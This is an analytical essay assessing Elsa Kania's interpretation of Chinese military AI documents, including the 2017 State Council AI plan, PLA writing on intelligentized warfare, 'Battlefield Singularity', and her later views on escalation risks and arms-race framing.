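# Elsa Kania's reading of Chinese military AI documents and doctrine

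## The Chinese sources and the translation of the 2017 AI plan

Elsa B. Kania is an American analyst of the Chinese military who works mainly from Chinese-language sources. She is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Her CNAS profile, *Elsa B. Kania*, lists her subjects as China's military strategy, command capabilities, defence innovation and emerging technologies. In 2017 she helped translate China's national AI plan into English. That November she published *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a long study of how Chinese officers and researchers expected AI to change war. How much such public documents reveal about the Chinese military's plans for AI depends a good deal on who issued them and to whom.

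### The Party's army and the state's plan

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, includes a navy, an air force and a missile force as well as an army. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state, and the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. The State Council is a separate institution, the executive branch of the Chinese government, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, its translation of a later AI policy.

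This division matters because the best-known Chinese document on AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan (AIDP) of July 2017, came from the State Council. The Chinese text, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), is addressed to the provincial governments, the State Council's own ministries and the institutions directly under it, but not to any military body. Kania wrote in November 2017 that she could find no formal PLA strategy for AI, and no consensus within the PLA on how AI would affect warfare.

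Two Chinese terms recur throughout the documents Kania read. Informatized warfare (信息化) is war built on information technology, networks and precision weapons. The PLA took up this goal in earnest after the first Gulf War, when American forces showed how far behind it had fallen. Intelligentized warfare (智能化) is the stage that PLA writers expect next, in which AI matters as much as information technology does now. Chinese planners also apply the noun, intelligentization, to factories, courts and cities.

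### What she reads, and how much weight it bears

Documents from bodies with decision-making power carry the most authority. These include state plans, though they bind ministries and provinces more than the military. In August 2016, the CMC's Joint Staff Department published an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, calling for AI in the PLA's joint command system. Kania returned to this article repeatedly in early 2017. It deserved the attention because it gave the view of a department rather than one officer.

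Leaders' speeches carry the authority of the speaker's rank but are often vague, as Xi's remarks on military innovation are. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, was more specific. In March 2017 the military newspaper *PLA Daily* reported his prediction that AI would change how units operate, what equipment they use and how they generate combat power. The prediction is important because of his post, but it was a public comment by a delegate to China's legislature, and no order followed from it.

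Books need more care, because a PLA officer's name on the cover is little proof that a book is authoritative. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* contrasts *Unrestricted Warfare*, which gives two colonels' own views, with *The Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 researchers produced at the Academy of Military Science, a body that reports to the CMC. In *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015), the analyst Peter Mattis repeats a rule of thumb from the American research organisation CNA that an authoritative book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee, and that the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated on it. Kania cited the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* for its forecast that war would become "unmanned, intangible, and silent". She also cited the PLA's official dictionary of 2011, which already defined an "intelligent weapon"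 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

Articles in *China Military Science*, the Academy's journal, rank below such books, and commentary in *PLA Daily* or on the website China Military Online ranks lower still. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who theorize grandly about information warfare are "often speaking only for themselves". The same caution applies to AI. Kania found the phrase "battlefield singularity", for a point at which combat moves faster than humans can think, in an article of this kind by one officer, Chen Hanghui.

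Patents, technical papers and procurement notices show what institutes are working on or what the PLA is trying to buy, but not how it plans to fight. For *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, her February 2017 testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2017) compiled a list of institutes working on drone swarms by searching patents for the Chinese words for a swarm of unmanned aircraft. She also cited an August 2016 notice on the PLA's purchasing website that sought data links for "bee swarm" drones. Together, the list and the notice are fair evidence that the PLA was paying for swarm research, but they do not show whether any swarm would have worked in combat.

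Even an authoritative text can mislead readers about the present. Mattis points out in *Observations on PLA Studies* that PLA publications often fail to separate existing capabilities and doctrine from those the military wants. Kania similarly acknowledged in the first note of her testimony that all of her open sources were limited and some might be untrue. She reported a claim by an engineer at a state missile company that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI, but added that no credible technical detail existed to verify it. She still thought some initial progress was plausible.

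### Intelligentization in early 2017

The February testimony was mostly about drones, but its later pages introduced the commissioners to "intelligentization". Kania had not yet settled on an English form and used both "intelligencized" and "intelligentized". She explained in a note that 智能化 could also be translated as "smart", but she preferred the longer word, partly because *China Military Science* had used it in English and partly because it preserved the parallel with "informatization". "Intelligentized warfare" suggests a new era, whereas "smart warfare" suggests better gadgets. The longer term is closer to what the PLA writers meant, but it also makes a loose concept seem more precise than it was.

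The article in *China Military Science* summarized a workshop on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016. PLA strategists took the match as a sign that a machine could do the kind of analysis that command requires. In June 2017, after AlphaGo had also beaten China's Ke Jie, Kania (2017) observed in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the PLA had usually drawn lessons from other countries' wars, but that a game had influenced its thinking on AI.

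That same month she published *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, the fullest of these early pieces, in the online journal The Strategy Bridge. The title names three stages, digitalization, networkization and intelligentization, which she credited to Major General Wang Kebin, former head of the PLA's informatization department. She had already described them that year in *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, in The National Interest. By her account, the PLA had put information technology into its platforms and was gradually connecting its command, communications and surveillance systems. It now wanted to integrate sensors and systems more deeply across the services. AI would then help it process the resulting information at scale and at machine speed.

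Wang had published the sequence in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, in an article about informatization. He presented it as the course of China's "information revolution", so in his scheme intelligentization is the last part of a programme already under way. Kania also called it a "final stage", but in the same paragraph she described it as a stage beyond informatization that would require deeper changes in how the PLA builds its forces. Her Chinese sources allow both readings, and the second is a much more dramatic forecast. Civilian planners used the same three terms a month later in the AIDP, where the State Council wrote of the economy and society rising from digitization and networkization to intelligentization. A PLA author who uses these terms may therefore be repeating the common language of Chinese technology policy rather than expressing a separate theory of war.

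Kania went furthest beyond her sources on human control. American officials at the time favoured teams of humans and machines, and American debate focused on keeping a person "in the loop", meaning that a human approves each action a machine takes. Kania suggested that the PLA might feel less bound by this. She argued that its commanders prefer to keep authority at the top and had used new communications to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct low-level units themselves, a practice known as skip-echelon command (越级指挥). Leaders who distrust their subordinates could find AI attractive as a way to bypass them. She presented all this as conjecture. Her evidence in The National Interest had been that concern about keeping humans in the loop seemed less common in PLA writing than in American debate, but what the open press leaves out is weak evidence of what a commander would accept. Her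 argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because leaders who dislike delegating to people may also dislike delegating to machines.

### The plan and its four translators

The State Council completed the AIDP on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. New America, an American think tank, published the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), on 1 August. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Kania. They took joint responsibility for errors, so the wording cannot be credited to any one of them.

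The State Council set targets for three dates:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

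The planners acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The plan's numerical targets deserve only moderate trust, because DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later suggested that the drafters might admit their dozen-year targets were "educated guesses".

The translation's title first read "Next Generation". In October 2018 Webster noted that he had changed it to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work, leaving the rest of the text as it was. The Chinese is 新一代, literally "new generation". Kania had used "Next Generation AI" in the heading of her own commentary in August 2017, but she made the same correction that November, explaining that "next generation" would be 下一代. The slip was small, but "next" suggests technology that has yet to arrive, and much of the plan concerns the spread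 of methods already in use, such as speech recognition and computer vision.

### "Military deduction"

Defence appears in several places in the AIDP. The State Council listed it among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025, and again in the aims for 2030. The plan covers defence mainly in one paragraph, the fourth of its "focus tasks", headed "Strengthen military-civilian integration in the AI domain". The State Council asked for regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, common technical standards, and the transfer of technology in both directions between civilian and military use. As the four translators put it, AI is to be a "strong support" in several fields, including "command and decision-making", "military deduction" and military equipment.

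Kania translated this sentence herself in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the commentary that the translators published alongside the plan. She called the support "powerful", which changes little. She wrote "command decision-making" where the joint translation has "command and decision-making". Her phrase is narrower because it refers to a commander's choices, while the joint version could cover everything involved in running a force. She also wrote "military-civil fusion" instead of "military-civilian integration". Both translate 军民融合, the policy of sharing technology, money and people between civilian and military institutions, and the joint translation itself varies between "civil-military" and "military-civilian" integration. In English, "fusion" suggests that the two sides have become one, but the plan's paragraph describes something more modest,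 a set of channels that officials still had to build.

Both versions translate 军事推演 as "military deduction", which means almost nothing to an English reader. Three months later, in a note to *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania explained that the term "seemingly" covered planning, analysis, war-gaming and simulation in support of strategy and campaigns. As an example, she gave the Chinese expression for war-gaming, *bingqi tuiyan*, which contains the same word *tuiyan*. She printed *bingqi* as 兵器 ("weapons") instead of 兵棋 ("war-game pieces"), which sounds nearly the same. The mistake does not affect her explanation, and she used the right characters elsewhere, in her citations of the PLA's war-gaming specialist Hu Xiaofeng.

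Better support comes from a 2016 article by the Joint Staff Department, which Kania had translated in February. It named three uses for AI: operational command, 方案推演 and support to decision-making. Kania translated the second as "program deduction", an equally opaque phrase that seems to mean working through plans before anyone carries them out. The State Council's list of July 2017 is very similar. This suggests that the State Council's paragraph reflected something the PLA had already asked for, though it doesn't prove that military staff supplied the wording. The similarity also fits Kania's explanation that the State Council wanted AI to help commanders test plans and choose between them. The paragraph contains no budget or deadline, and doesn't mention autonomous weapons or intelligentized warfare. Kania was drawing on her knowledge of military writers when she ended her commentary by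 saying that the PLA would use these advances in future "intelligentized" warfare.

### A wish list or an agenda

The translators disagreed about what kind of document the plan was. Creemers, who wrote the first part of the commentary, placed it in the tradition of central planning. He argued that the Moon landing had one clear objective, whereas this plan was "a Santa's list of desiderata" with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He still took the plan seriously because officials had used significant political capital to draft it and would put considerable resources behind it. But he thought foreigners focused too much on the military. Modernizing the PLA was one goal among others, such as containing healthcare costs in an ageing country, improving transport in the big cities and making civil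 servants more accountable.

Triolo and Webster believed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was behind the plan, and that the declining ministry had found a way to stay relevant through AI. They expected private companies to do most of the leading.

Kania took the same length and detail as a sign of seriousness. She wrote that the plan had an extensive agenda with sustained focus and significant funding, whereas mere rhetoric about innovation might have stayed aspirational. She also wrote that China might surpass the United States. Most of her part concerned talent, foreign investment and research. She turned to the military at the end and cautioned that moving breakthroughs from civilian to military use would "not necessarily be straightforward".

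Creemers has the better argument about the military's place in the plan. The AIDP's addressees were civilian, and one paragraph among pages on farming, hospitals, courts and schools does not make it a military strategy. His remark about placatory phrases is harder to apply because he did not say which ones he meant, and the military paragraph's match with the Joint Staff Department's list is evidence against treating it as padding. Kania was right that the state's purposes for AI included command decisions and war-gaming. To learn how officers imagined using AI in battle, she had to turn to their own writings, which carry less authority than a State Council plan but say much more about war.

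## The argument of "Battlefield Singularity", November 2017

Kania brought those writings together in *Battlefield Singularity*, which CNAS published on 28 November 2017. The report has 335 endnotes, but she called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". Her main claim was that the PLA might be changing its strategy. Since the 1990s it had looked for weak points in American forces, but she argued that it now saw AI as a field in which it could compete directly with the United States and perhaps overtake it.

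### A chance to overtake

The argument starts from PLA strategists' fear that AI would open another "generational gap" with the American military, as information technology had. They measure themselves against that military, which they call the "powerful adversary" (强敌). Kania found this fear in the AlphaGo workshop summary in *China Military Science*. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology, so the summary is good evidence of what leading military academics feared. Xi had also urged the PLA in 2014 to close the gap with the United States, but his remarks, as she reports them, concern military innovation in general.

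American plans added to the fear. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a US defence strategy of the mid-2010s to gain a new military advantage through AI and autonomy. They listed much the same uses for AI as the Pentagon and borrowed its terms for human-machine cooperation, without always defining them. But Chinese interest in the subject predated the American strategy. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University whom Kania cites on the Third Offset, published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s.

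The PLA's earlier answer to American strength was the "trump card" weapon (杀手锏), which targets vulnerabilities in an enemy's battle networks. AI looked more promising because the United States had no decisive lead in it, so the PLA could attempt "leapfrog development" (跨越发展) instead of following the American path. Kania expected the PLA to keep using the trump-card approach while it tried to leapfrog the United States. Using a drone swarm to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences, for example, would apply new technology to that older approach.

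Kania's confidence that China could compete came mostly from civilian research. Chinese teams had dominated ImageNet, a computer-vision contest, in 2016 and 2017, and a major AI conference in 2017 accepted about as many papers from China as from the United States. But LinkedIn data showed 850,000 people working in AI in the United States and only 50,000 in China. Kania considered talent a present weakness but also a potential advantage, because of China's large population and new degree programmes. Both may be true, but it is hard to say what evidence about talent would have counted against her forecast.

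She also drew a parallel with the Soviet Union. The United States had better information technology in the late Cold War, but Soviet officers were the first to see how it would change warfare. They devised the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which links sensors directly to long-range weapons. Kania suggested that the PLA might likewise be first to work out how to fight with AI, partly because its strategists shared the Soviets' "holistic, dialectical" way of thinking. This is the weakest step in her argument, because she offered little evidence for a Chinese cognitive style and the Soviet case shows that good theory achieves little without the means to apply it. American forces, rather than Soviet ones, used such weapons in the Gulf War and alarmed the PLA.

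The role of one phrase in Kania's argument depends heavily on how it is translated. Liu Guozhi urged the PLA to seize the opportunity for 弯道超车, which literally means overtaking on a bend. Kania translated it as "change paradigms", and did the same with the headline of a 2016 *PLA Daily* article on defence technology. She gave the literal meaning in a footnote. Liu's next sentence, which warns that whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted, gives some support to her translation.

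The Chinese phrase describes a driver who overtakes on a bend, still on the same road and in the same race. It is about who is ahead, whereas Kania's English, "changing paradigms", suggests a new theory of war. (Another Chinese expression, 换道超车, overtaking by changing lanes, would be closer to her wording.) The difference matters because her executive summary uses "changing paradigms", without the Chinese, to describe what the PLA intends. Liu's words are good evidence that a senior officer hoped to pass the United States, but not that the PLA knew how to change the character of war.

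### Companies, breadth and command

Kania expected that if the PLA did develop its own approach to AI, military-civil fusion would be one reason. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had been licensed to do business with the PLA since 2014. It was apparently also working with the PLA on a voice module that could help intelligence analysts, though the web page cited for this had gone offline. The former Shenyang Military Region, on the North Korean border, used machine translation from YaTrans. Li Deyi chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence while serving as a PLA major general. By November 2017, two CMC bodies were among the agencies responsible for carrying out the AIDP, which gave the military a formal role in a plan addressed to civilians.

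These examples show contact between civilian researchers and the military, but not that the PLA absorbed new technology faster than the Pentagon. Kania acknowledged that the PLA preferred to buy from the state arms industry and that private companies had trouble meeting its standards and might not want the work. Some civilian algorithms would also need retraining on military data, which the PLA struggled to collect and share. She still thought military-civil fusion could become a structural advantage, which is consistent with her evidence but not shown by it to be likely.

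Kania also thought the PLA's idea of intelligentization was broader than American plans. PLA writers imagined AI throughout the force, while the Pentagon was concentrating on narrower projects such as Maven, which aimed to have an algorithm analysing drone video in a war zone by the end of 2017. The comparison is uneven, because she was largely setting Chinese hopes against an American programme with a deadline.

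Kania was most interested in the PLA's focus on AI that would help commanders make decisions. Much of the thinking behind it came from AlphaGo's victories at Go and from Deep Green, a DARPA research programme.

### AlphaGo and Deep Green

PLA strategists cared about AlphaGo because they saw Go as a model of command. In *PLA Daily* in June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. AlphaGo had also found moves that surprised its human opponents, which suggested that a machine might contribute more to strategy than fast calculation. This appealed to the PLA, which had no recent combat experience and had long relied on simulations and war games to develop its ideas and train its officers. It could imagine a machine as a more demanding opponent in those games.

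Go is a poor model of war in some ways, since both players see the whole board and the rules never change. In the same article, Chen and Zhou were enthusiastic about AlphaGo but also recognized that a machine commander would be hard to build, and Kania used the article as her source for the main obstacles to AI in command. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, and a military has trouble assembling complete data even about its own forces, let alone an enemy's. The "art of command" also still seemed to require human creativity.

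Deep Green was closer to a real command system. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme in the mid-2000s to help commanders make decisions faster than the enemy during battle. The software was supposed to generate possible courses of action, predict how each might turn out and help the commander choose between them. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University analysed the programme in a July 2016 lecture, and he and four colleagues returned to it in a journal article that December. An academic from the same university also asked Kania about it, which strengthened her impression that the PLA was interested.

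Kania inferred that the PLA might try to build a system similar to Deep Green and could succeed in the foreseeable future. The PLA's interest is well documented, but her assessment of its capability is a guess. Deep Green also weakens her suggestion that a focus on command might set the PLA apart from the US military, because PLA researchers were studying an American programme.

### What the institutes had built

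Drone swarms drew the most publicity. In November 2016 CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, worked with Tsinghua University and a private company to fly 67 small fixed-wing drones that communicated and coordinated with one another. In June 2017 CETC launched 119 drones by catapult and flew them in complex formations. Another company had flown 1,000 drones at a Guangzhou air show earlier that year, but Kania said it was unclear how sophisticated that display was or whether the military had any part in it.

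CETC's flights are better evidence because the company develops military technology. But we can learn little about combat from a formation that flies without jamming or enemy fire, and the number of drones doesn't show how autonomous they are. Chinese media coverage included a computer animation of a swarm destroying a missile launcher. Kania's most direct evidence for the idea of a swarm attack on an aircraft carrier was a display she had seen at the Military Museum in Beijing in August 2017.

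Kania expected some of the earliest benefits in intelligence work. Software that combined sensor data and sorted satellite images could relieve what PLA writers called a "bottleneck" for commanders, although the services often kept their data in separate systems. For cyber and electronic warfare, she relied largely on patents and technical papers, such as one CETC institute's patent on a way to detect network intrusions with deep neural networks.

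War-gaming produced a clearer result than most of Kania's other examples, which have no score. In September 2017, an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat top human teams 7 to 1 at the finals of a national contest at the National Defense University. But Kania did not describe the game's rules or how much each side could see of the other's forces. Without those details, the result is weak evidence of how well the system would advise a commander in a real war.

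Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology came closest to a working command system. Since 2006 the team had tried to add AI and automation to the PLA's command software so that officers could plan faster. By December 2015 it had finished a new system, and some units had received it, at least for trials. The *People's Daily* called Liu's work an "external brain" (外脑) for command and control. The details came mainly from admiring profiles of Liu that state media ran that month, and Kania noted that there was little information about what the system did. She concluded that the PLA "could be on track" to achieve such capabilities. The evidence would also fit a conventional planning tool with some added automation.

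Six of Kania's statements that the PLA was funding a particular kind of research, from data links for swarms to decision aids for fighter pilots, have an endnote that only offers the sources on request. She may have had good reasons for withholding them, but readers cannot check those six claims from the paper alone.

### Chen Hanghui's singularity

The report's title comes from an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. China Military Online published it on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. As Kania summarizes it, Chen expected AI and the integration of humans with machines to speed up combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace. Commanders would then have to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while humans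 remained planners, administrators and commanders.

Kania attributed the singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but all four endnotes supporting her account of it cite Chen's article. One officer writing on a military website cannot represent the PLA, and the plural hides how little evidence she had. Putting the singularity in the title also weakened her caveat that the PLA had no consensus on AI.

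The broader expectation that AI would transform command has better support. Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya of the National Defense University wrote about it in *China Military Science* in July 2016, and Kania cites them on the growing need for speed. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) is a study of intelligent warfare based on articles by Chinese writers. By April 2023, *PLA Daily* had run more than 70 instalments of a column on intelligentized warfare, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Many Chinese writers took the subject seriously, but they did not necessarily share Chen's view that humans would fall behind.

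Li Renbo and Huang Jin urged caution in September 2017, reminding military readers that AI was not "all powerful". In January 2017, Yang Xueshan, a former senior official at the industry ministry, had argued that intelligentization was the core of informatization, which makes it sound less like a new era. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), developed a similar view in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They agreed that AI would speed up decisions in combat, but thought it would do so by improving the units and networks of an informatized force. They called the result informatized warfare based on intelligent units.

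The idea also appeared in American writing. Kania's endnotes list "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article by the retired American general John Allen and the technologist Amir Husain about war at machine speed. Paul Scharre, the CNAS analyst who wrote the preface to her report, later described a "singularity" in warfare as a point at which humans cannot keep up with AI tactics. His description appears in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

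### Humans in and out of the loop

In the executive summary, Kania wrote that the PLA "could prove less adverse" (she meant "averse") to taking humans out of the loop to gain an advantage, though she said in the same sentence that it recognized the importance of human-machine collaboration and was probably concerned about control. Her suggestion goes further than Chen, who by Kania's own account kept a human supervisor.

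The body of the report is more cautious. Kania wrote there that some PLA thinkers openly discussed taking humans out of the loop, but added in a footnote that a consensus on the question was unlikely. She did not expect the PLA to move towards full autonomy soon. Liu Guozhi, the most authoritative officer she cited on this point, thought the highest form of intelligence would combine humans and machines.

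Kania now acknowledged that the PLA's habit of centralized command could either encourage or limit its use of AI. She pointed out that the CMC kept direct control of China's missile forces and of its space, cyber and electronic warfare units, and that the PLA's leaders might be reluctant to hand any authority to AI. That summer Tencent had shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Communist Party, and Kania thought any sign of a similar challenge to Party authority could also hold back military AI.

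Kania drew part of her contrast between China and the United States from American officials. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had championed the Third Offset, predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His prediction is an American theory about authoritarian governments, not evidence from Chinese sources. Ashton Carter, the former defence secretary, had said that the US military would "never" pursue true autonomy. But Kania described the Pentagon's 2012 directive as requiring human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each action. She also questioned what "in the loop" meant if a human chose a target from intelligence that a machine had processed.

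China had called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons in a December 2016 paper for a United Nations conference. Kania was sceptical because the PLA often treats international law as a means of struggle, which it calls "legal warfare" (法律战), rather than as a constraint. That is a good reason to discount the paper, but the PLA's real preference remains unknown. On this evidence, the footnote is a better guide to the PLA's position than the summary.

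### Advice for Washington

Kania's recommendations depend less on the singularity than on her claim that Chinese AI research was catching up. She wanted the Pentagon to follow Chinese military research more closely and to run war games against opponents with different command cultures. She also objected to the Trump administration's proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for intelligent systems by 10 per cent, to $175 million. She argued that the government should fund basic research and technology with little immediate commercial value, because private investors would not.

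On talent, she recommended more scholarships, better technical education and more effort to attract leading researchers from abroad. She also wanted the Pentagon to buy technology faster and offer AI specialists short periods of government service.

Her advice on technology transfer was more guarded. Chinese investors had put $19 billion into American technology companies between 2012 and mid-2017, and Kania supported tighter screening of foreign investment where the risk was clear. She suggested that controls might work on critical hardware, such as machine-learning chips, but that knowledge and people would be much harder to contain and broad restrictions could damage American innovation. Kania argued that even a complete cut-off would not remove the challenge, because China could increasingly innovate without foreign help. She also proposed measures against accidental escalation.

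### The five-year lead

Kania wrote that the United States might keep its edge "for the time being" but was unlikely to sustain a decisive advantage in the long term. She gave no date for the end of the American lead. Two days after the report's publication, however, TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) attributed to it a prediction that the lead would vanish after another five years.

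The figure probably came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stewart (2017) covered Kania's findings for Reuters in *China racing for AI military edge over U.S* on the day the report came out. Wang's version of that story for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *China racing for AI military edge over US*, includes a forecast that Schmidt had made at an earlier CNAS conference. He assumed that the American lead would continue for five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". Tucker (2017) had reported Schmidt's views in *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* on 1 November, four weeks before Kania's report appeared. Both the forecast and the report were connected to CNAS, so a hurried reader could easily have confused them.

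Wang also trimmed Kania's conclusion, quoting her as saying that China had become a "true peer" competitor that might overtake the United States, but leaving out the opening of her sentence, where she said the United States remained ahead for the time being. In her own summary, Kania makes the milder claim that China "sees itself" as close to catching up.

Other coverage that week placed her work in a larger story about an arms race. The *Newsweek* article *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence* (O'Connor, 2017) featured Kania but was about a different report, by Work and the data company Govini. CNN's *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) reported that Work thought the United States faced another "Sputnik moment". TNW passed on Kania's advice about research, talent and technology transfer, but its quotations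 all came from the executive summary. It repeated her line about "certain PLA thinkers" without mentioning that the idea came from a single article.

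## Revisions and warnings about an arms race, 2018 to 2021

Kania ended *Battlefield Singularity* with the concern that military AI could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war neither government wanted, though most of the press coverage was about which country was ahead. She kept returning to the danger of an unwanted war over the next four years, while she grew more sceptical of the phrase "arms race" and more cautious about what the PLA could do.

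### From faster decisions to escalation

Kania argued briefly that each military wants to decide faster than its enemy, so it automates weapons and perhaps parts of its command system. Automated systems make mistakes that no human would, the other side misreads what it sees, and the fighting spreads before political leaders can stop it. She called this "momentum-driven escalation".

The pressure to automate is the best documented part. Ships' missile defences were already highly automated in 2017, because an incoming missile leaves a crew very little time. Chen Hanghui and other PLA writers expected similar pressure elsewhere on the battlefield. But a government deciding whether to start a war usually has more time than a ship's crew. Kania also acknowledged that it was uncertain when greater autonomy would bring a clear advantage. Her account of the PLA's centralized command gives another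 reason to doubt that its leaders would hand such decisions to machines.

Kania (2017) had explained the problem of machine error more fully that September in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, which looked at routine tools rather than "killer robots". An algorithm that sorts satellite images might report a threat that isn't there, or a translation program might garble a piece of intelligence. Neither program fires a weapon, but a commander might act on the result. Her remark that AI was "far from intelligent" has dated, but her argument depends only on machines failing in unfamiliar ways when conditions differ from those they were built for. She also conceded that AI could correct some human biases. Machines should therefore be compared with the analysts they would replace or assist, but she gave no error rates for either.

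A Stanley Center article on the risks of automation cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 with human operators nominally in control, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Having people in the loop did not prevent the accident, which is better evidence that people under pressure misread machines than that machines make inhuman mistakes.

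Kania's account of how rivals might misread each other is more speculative. She suggested that American and Chinese algorithms might interact in unexpected ways because their developers had trained them on different data, but she gave no example. Her point about sabotage is stronger. PLA strategists had discussed interfering with an enemy's AI, and even altering it to cause an "uprising" against its owner. If a system behaved strangely in a crisis, its operators might not be able to tell a fault from an attack. Gregory Allen, another CNAS analyst, later raised the simpler problem that when an autonomous system responds to an incident, the troops facing it may not know whether a human commander made the decision.

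The last step, from misreading to a wider war, has the least evidence. The United States and Iran were already exchanging fire on the day of the Vincennes disaster, yet the disaster did not lead to a wider war. For a misreading to cause one, leaders would have to act on bad information without time to check it, or have already given machines the authority to strike. Kania's argument is most plausible for cyber operations, where events move quickly and the rules were loose. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempted cyberspace. In August 2017 the Pentagon bought the technology behind Mayhem, a program that finds and patches software flaws automatically, and Kania warned that militaries could use similar techniques to attack.

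Some Chinese specialists share the concern. Lawfare has quoted PLA-affiliated experts who warn of "uncontrolled conflict escalation", though their articles are not official PLA guidance.

### Safeguards instead of a ban

In the 2017 report, Kania proposed that the Pentagon set up a working group of military and technical experts, including some from private companies and national laboratories. The group would study how military AI might fail, how an enemy might manipulate it, and how either could affect a crisis. She also wanted a standard procedure for testing systems before the military used them, and "circuit breakers" to stop a system that went wrong.

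Her September article also proposed, as safeguards, that militaries have more than one way to check an algorithm's output and be able to explain how the algorithm reached it. A second check would most directly address the false alarm in a satellite image. But checking takes time, and militaries automate largely to save time. Circuit breakers have a similar weakness, since a commander who expects the enemy to keep fighting at machine speed has little reason to switch off automated systems first.

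In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018), Kania cited permissive action links as a Cold War precedent. The United States developed these devices, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorization, and later shared the technology openly. The comparison works well for testing and for locks on weapons, because a state gains from controlling its own arsenal whatever its rival does, but less well for safeguards that slow a military down.

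She also recommended unofficial talks between the United States and China. "Track 2" talks are between private experts, while "Track 1.5" talks include officials acting unofficially. According to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. That year, in CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Kania and Andrew Imbrie considered what such cooperation might involve and cautioned that collaboration on safety had drawbacks as well as benefits. One likely drawback is that making a rival's weapons more reliable also makes them more useful in war.

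She preferred these measures because she thought an outright ban on autonomous weapons was not feasible. In her view, major powers would not give up technology they considered critical to their future strength. They did not trust one another, could not agree on what to ban and would struggle to verify compliance. Much of the technology came from private companies, and even the Islamic State was using cheap commercial drones. In Defense One, Kania also pointed to an earlier UN group on information security. The group had agreed that international law applied in cyberspace, but the process later failed because of differences among the great powers.

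Verification is the hardest of these problems to solve. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can let a drone that needed human approval one day act without it the next. Her argument that commercial technology had already spread is weaker. Lasers were in wide use when states agreed in 1995 to ban those designed to blind people. That example shows that states can ban a particular weapon without stopping the spread of its underlying technology, though it does not show that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, because they are more valuable to a military and harder to define.

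### From arms race to security dilemma

In the title of her March 2017 article for The National Interest, Kania asked whether AI would be the next "arms race" between the United States and China. This was her first well-known use of the phrase, which does not appear in the article itself. That November, she warned of "destabilizing arms race dynamics" in the summary of her CNAS report.

By then people used the phrase "arms race" to support opposite policies, and Scharre gives examples in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 2015 AI researchers warned of an arms race in an open letter against autonomous weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, called for more investment in AI and said of the arms race that the United States was "not yet in it".

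In an April 2018 article for Defense One, Kania rejected the phrase "arms race" as "too simplistic". She argued that AI was a set of techniques rather than a weapon. Militaries could use it to maintain equipment, move supplies and analyse video, and its effects on jobs and inequality might matter more to national security than new weapons. American and Chinese companies and researchers also worked together.

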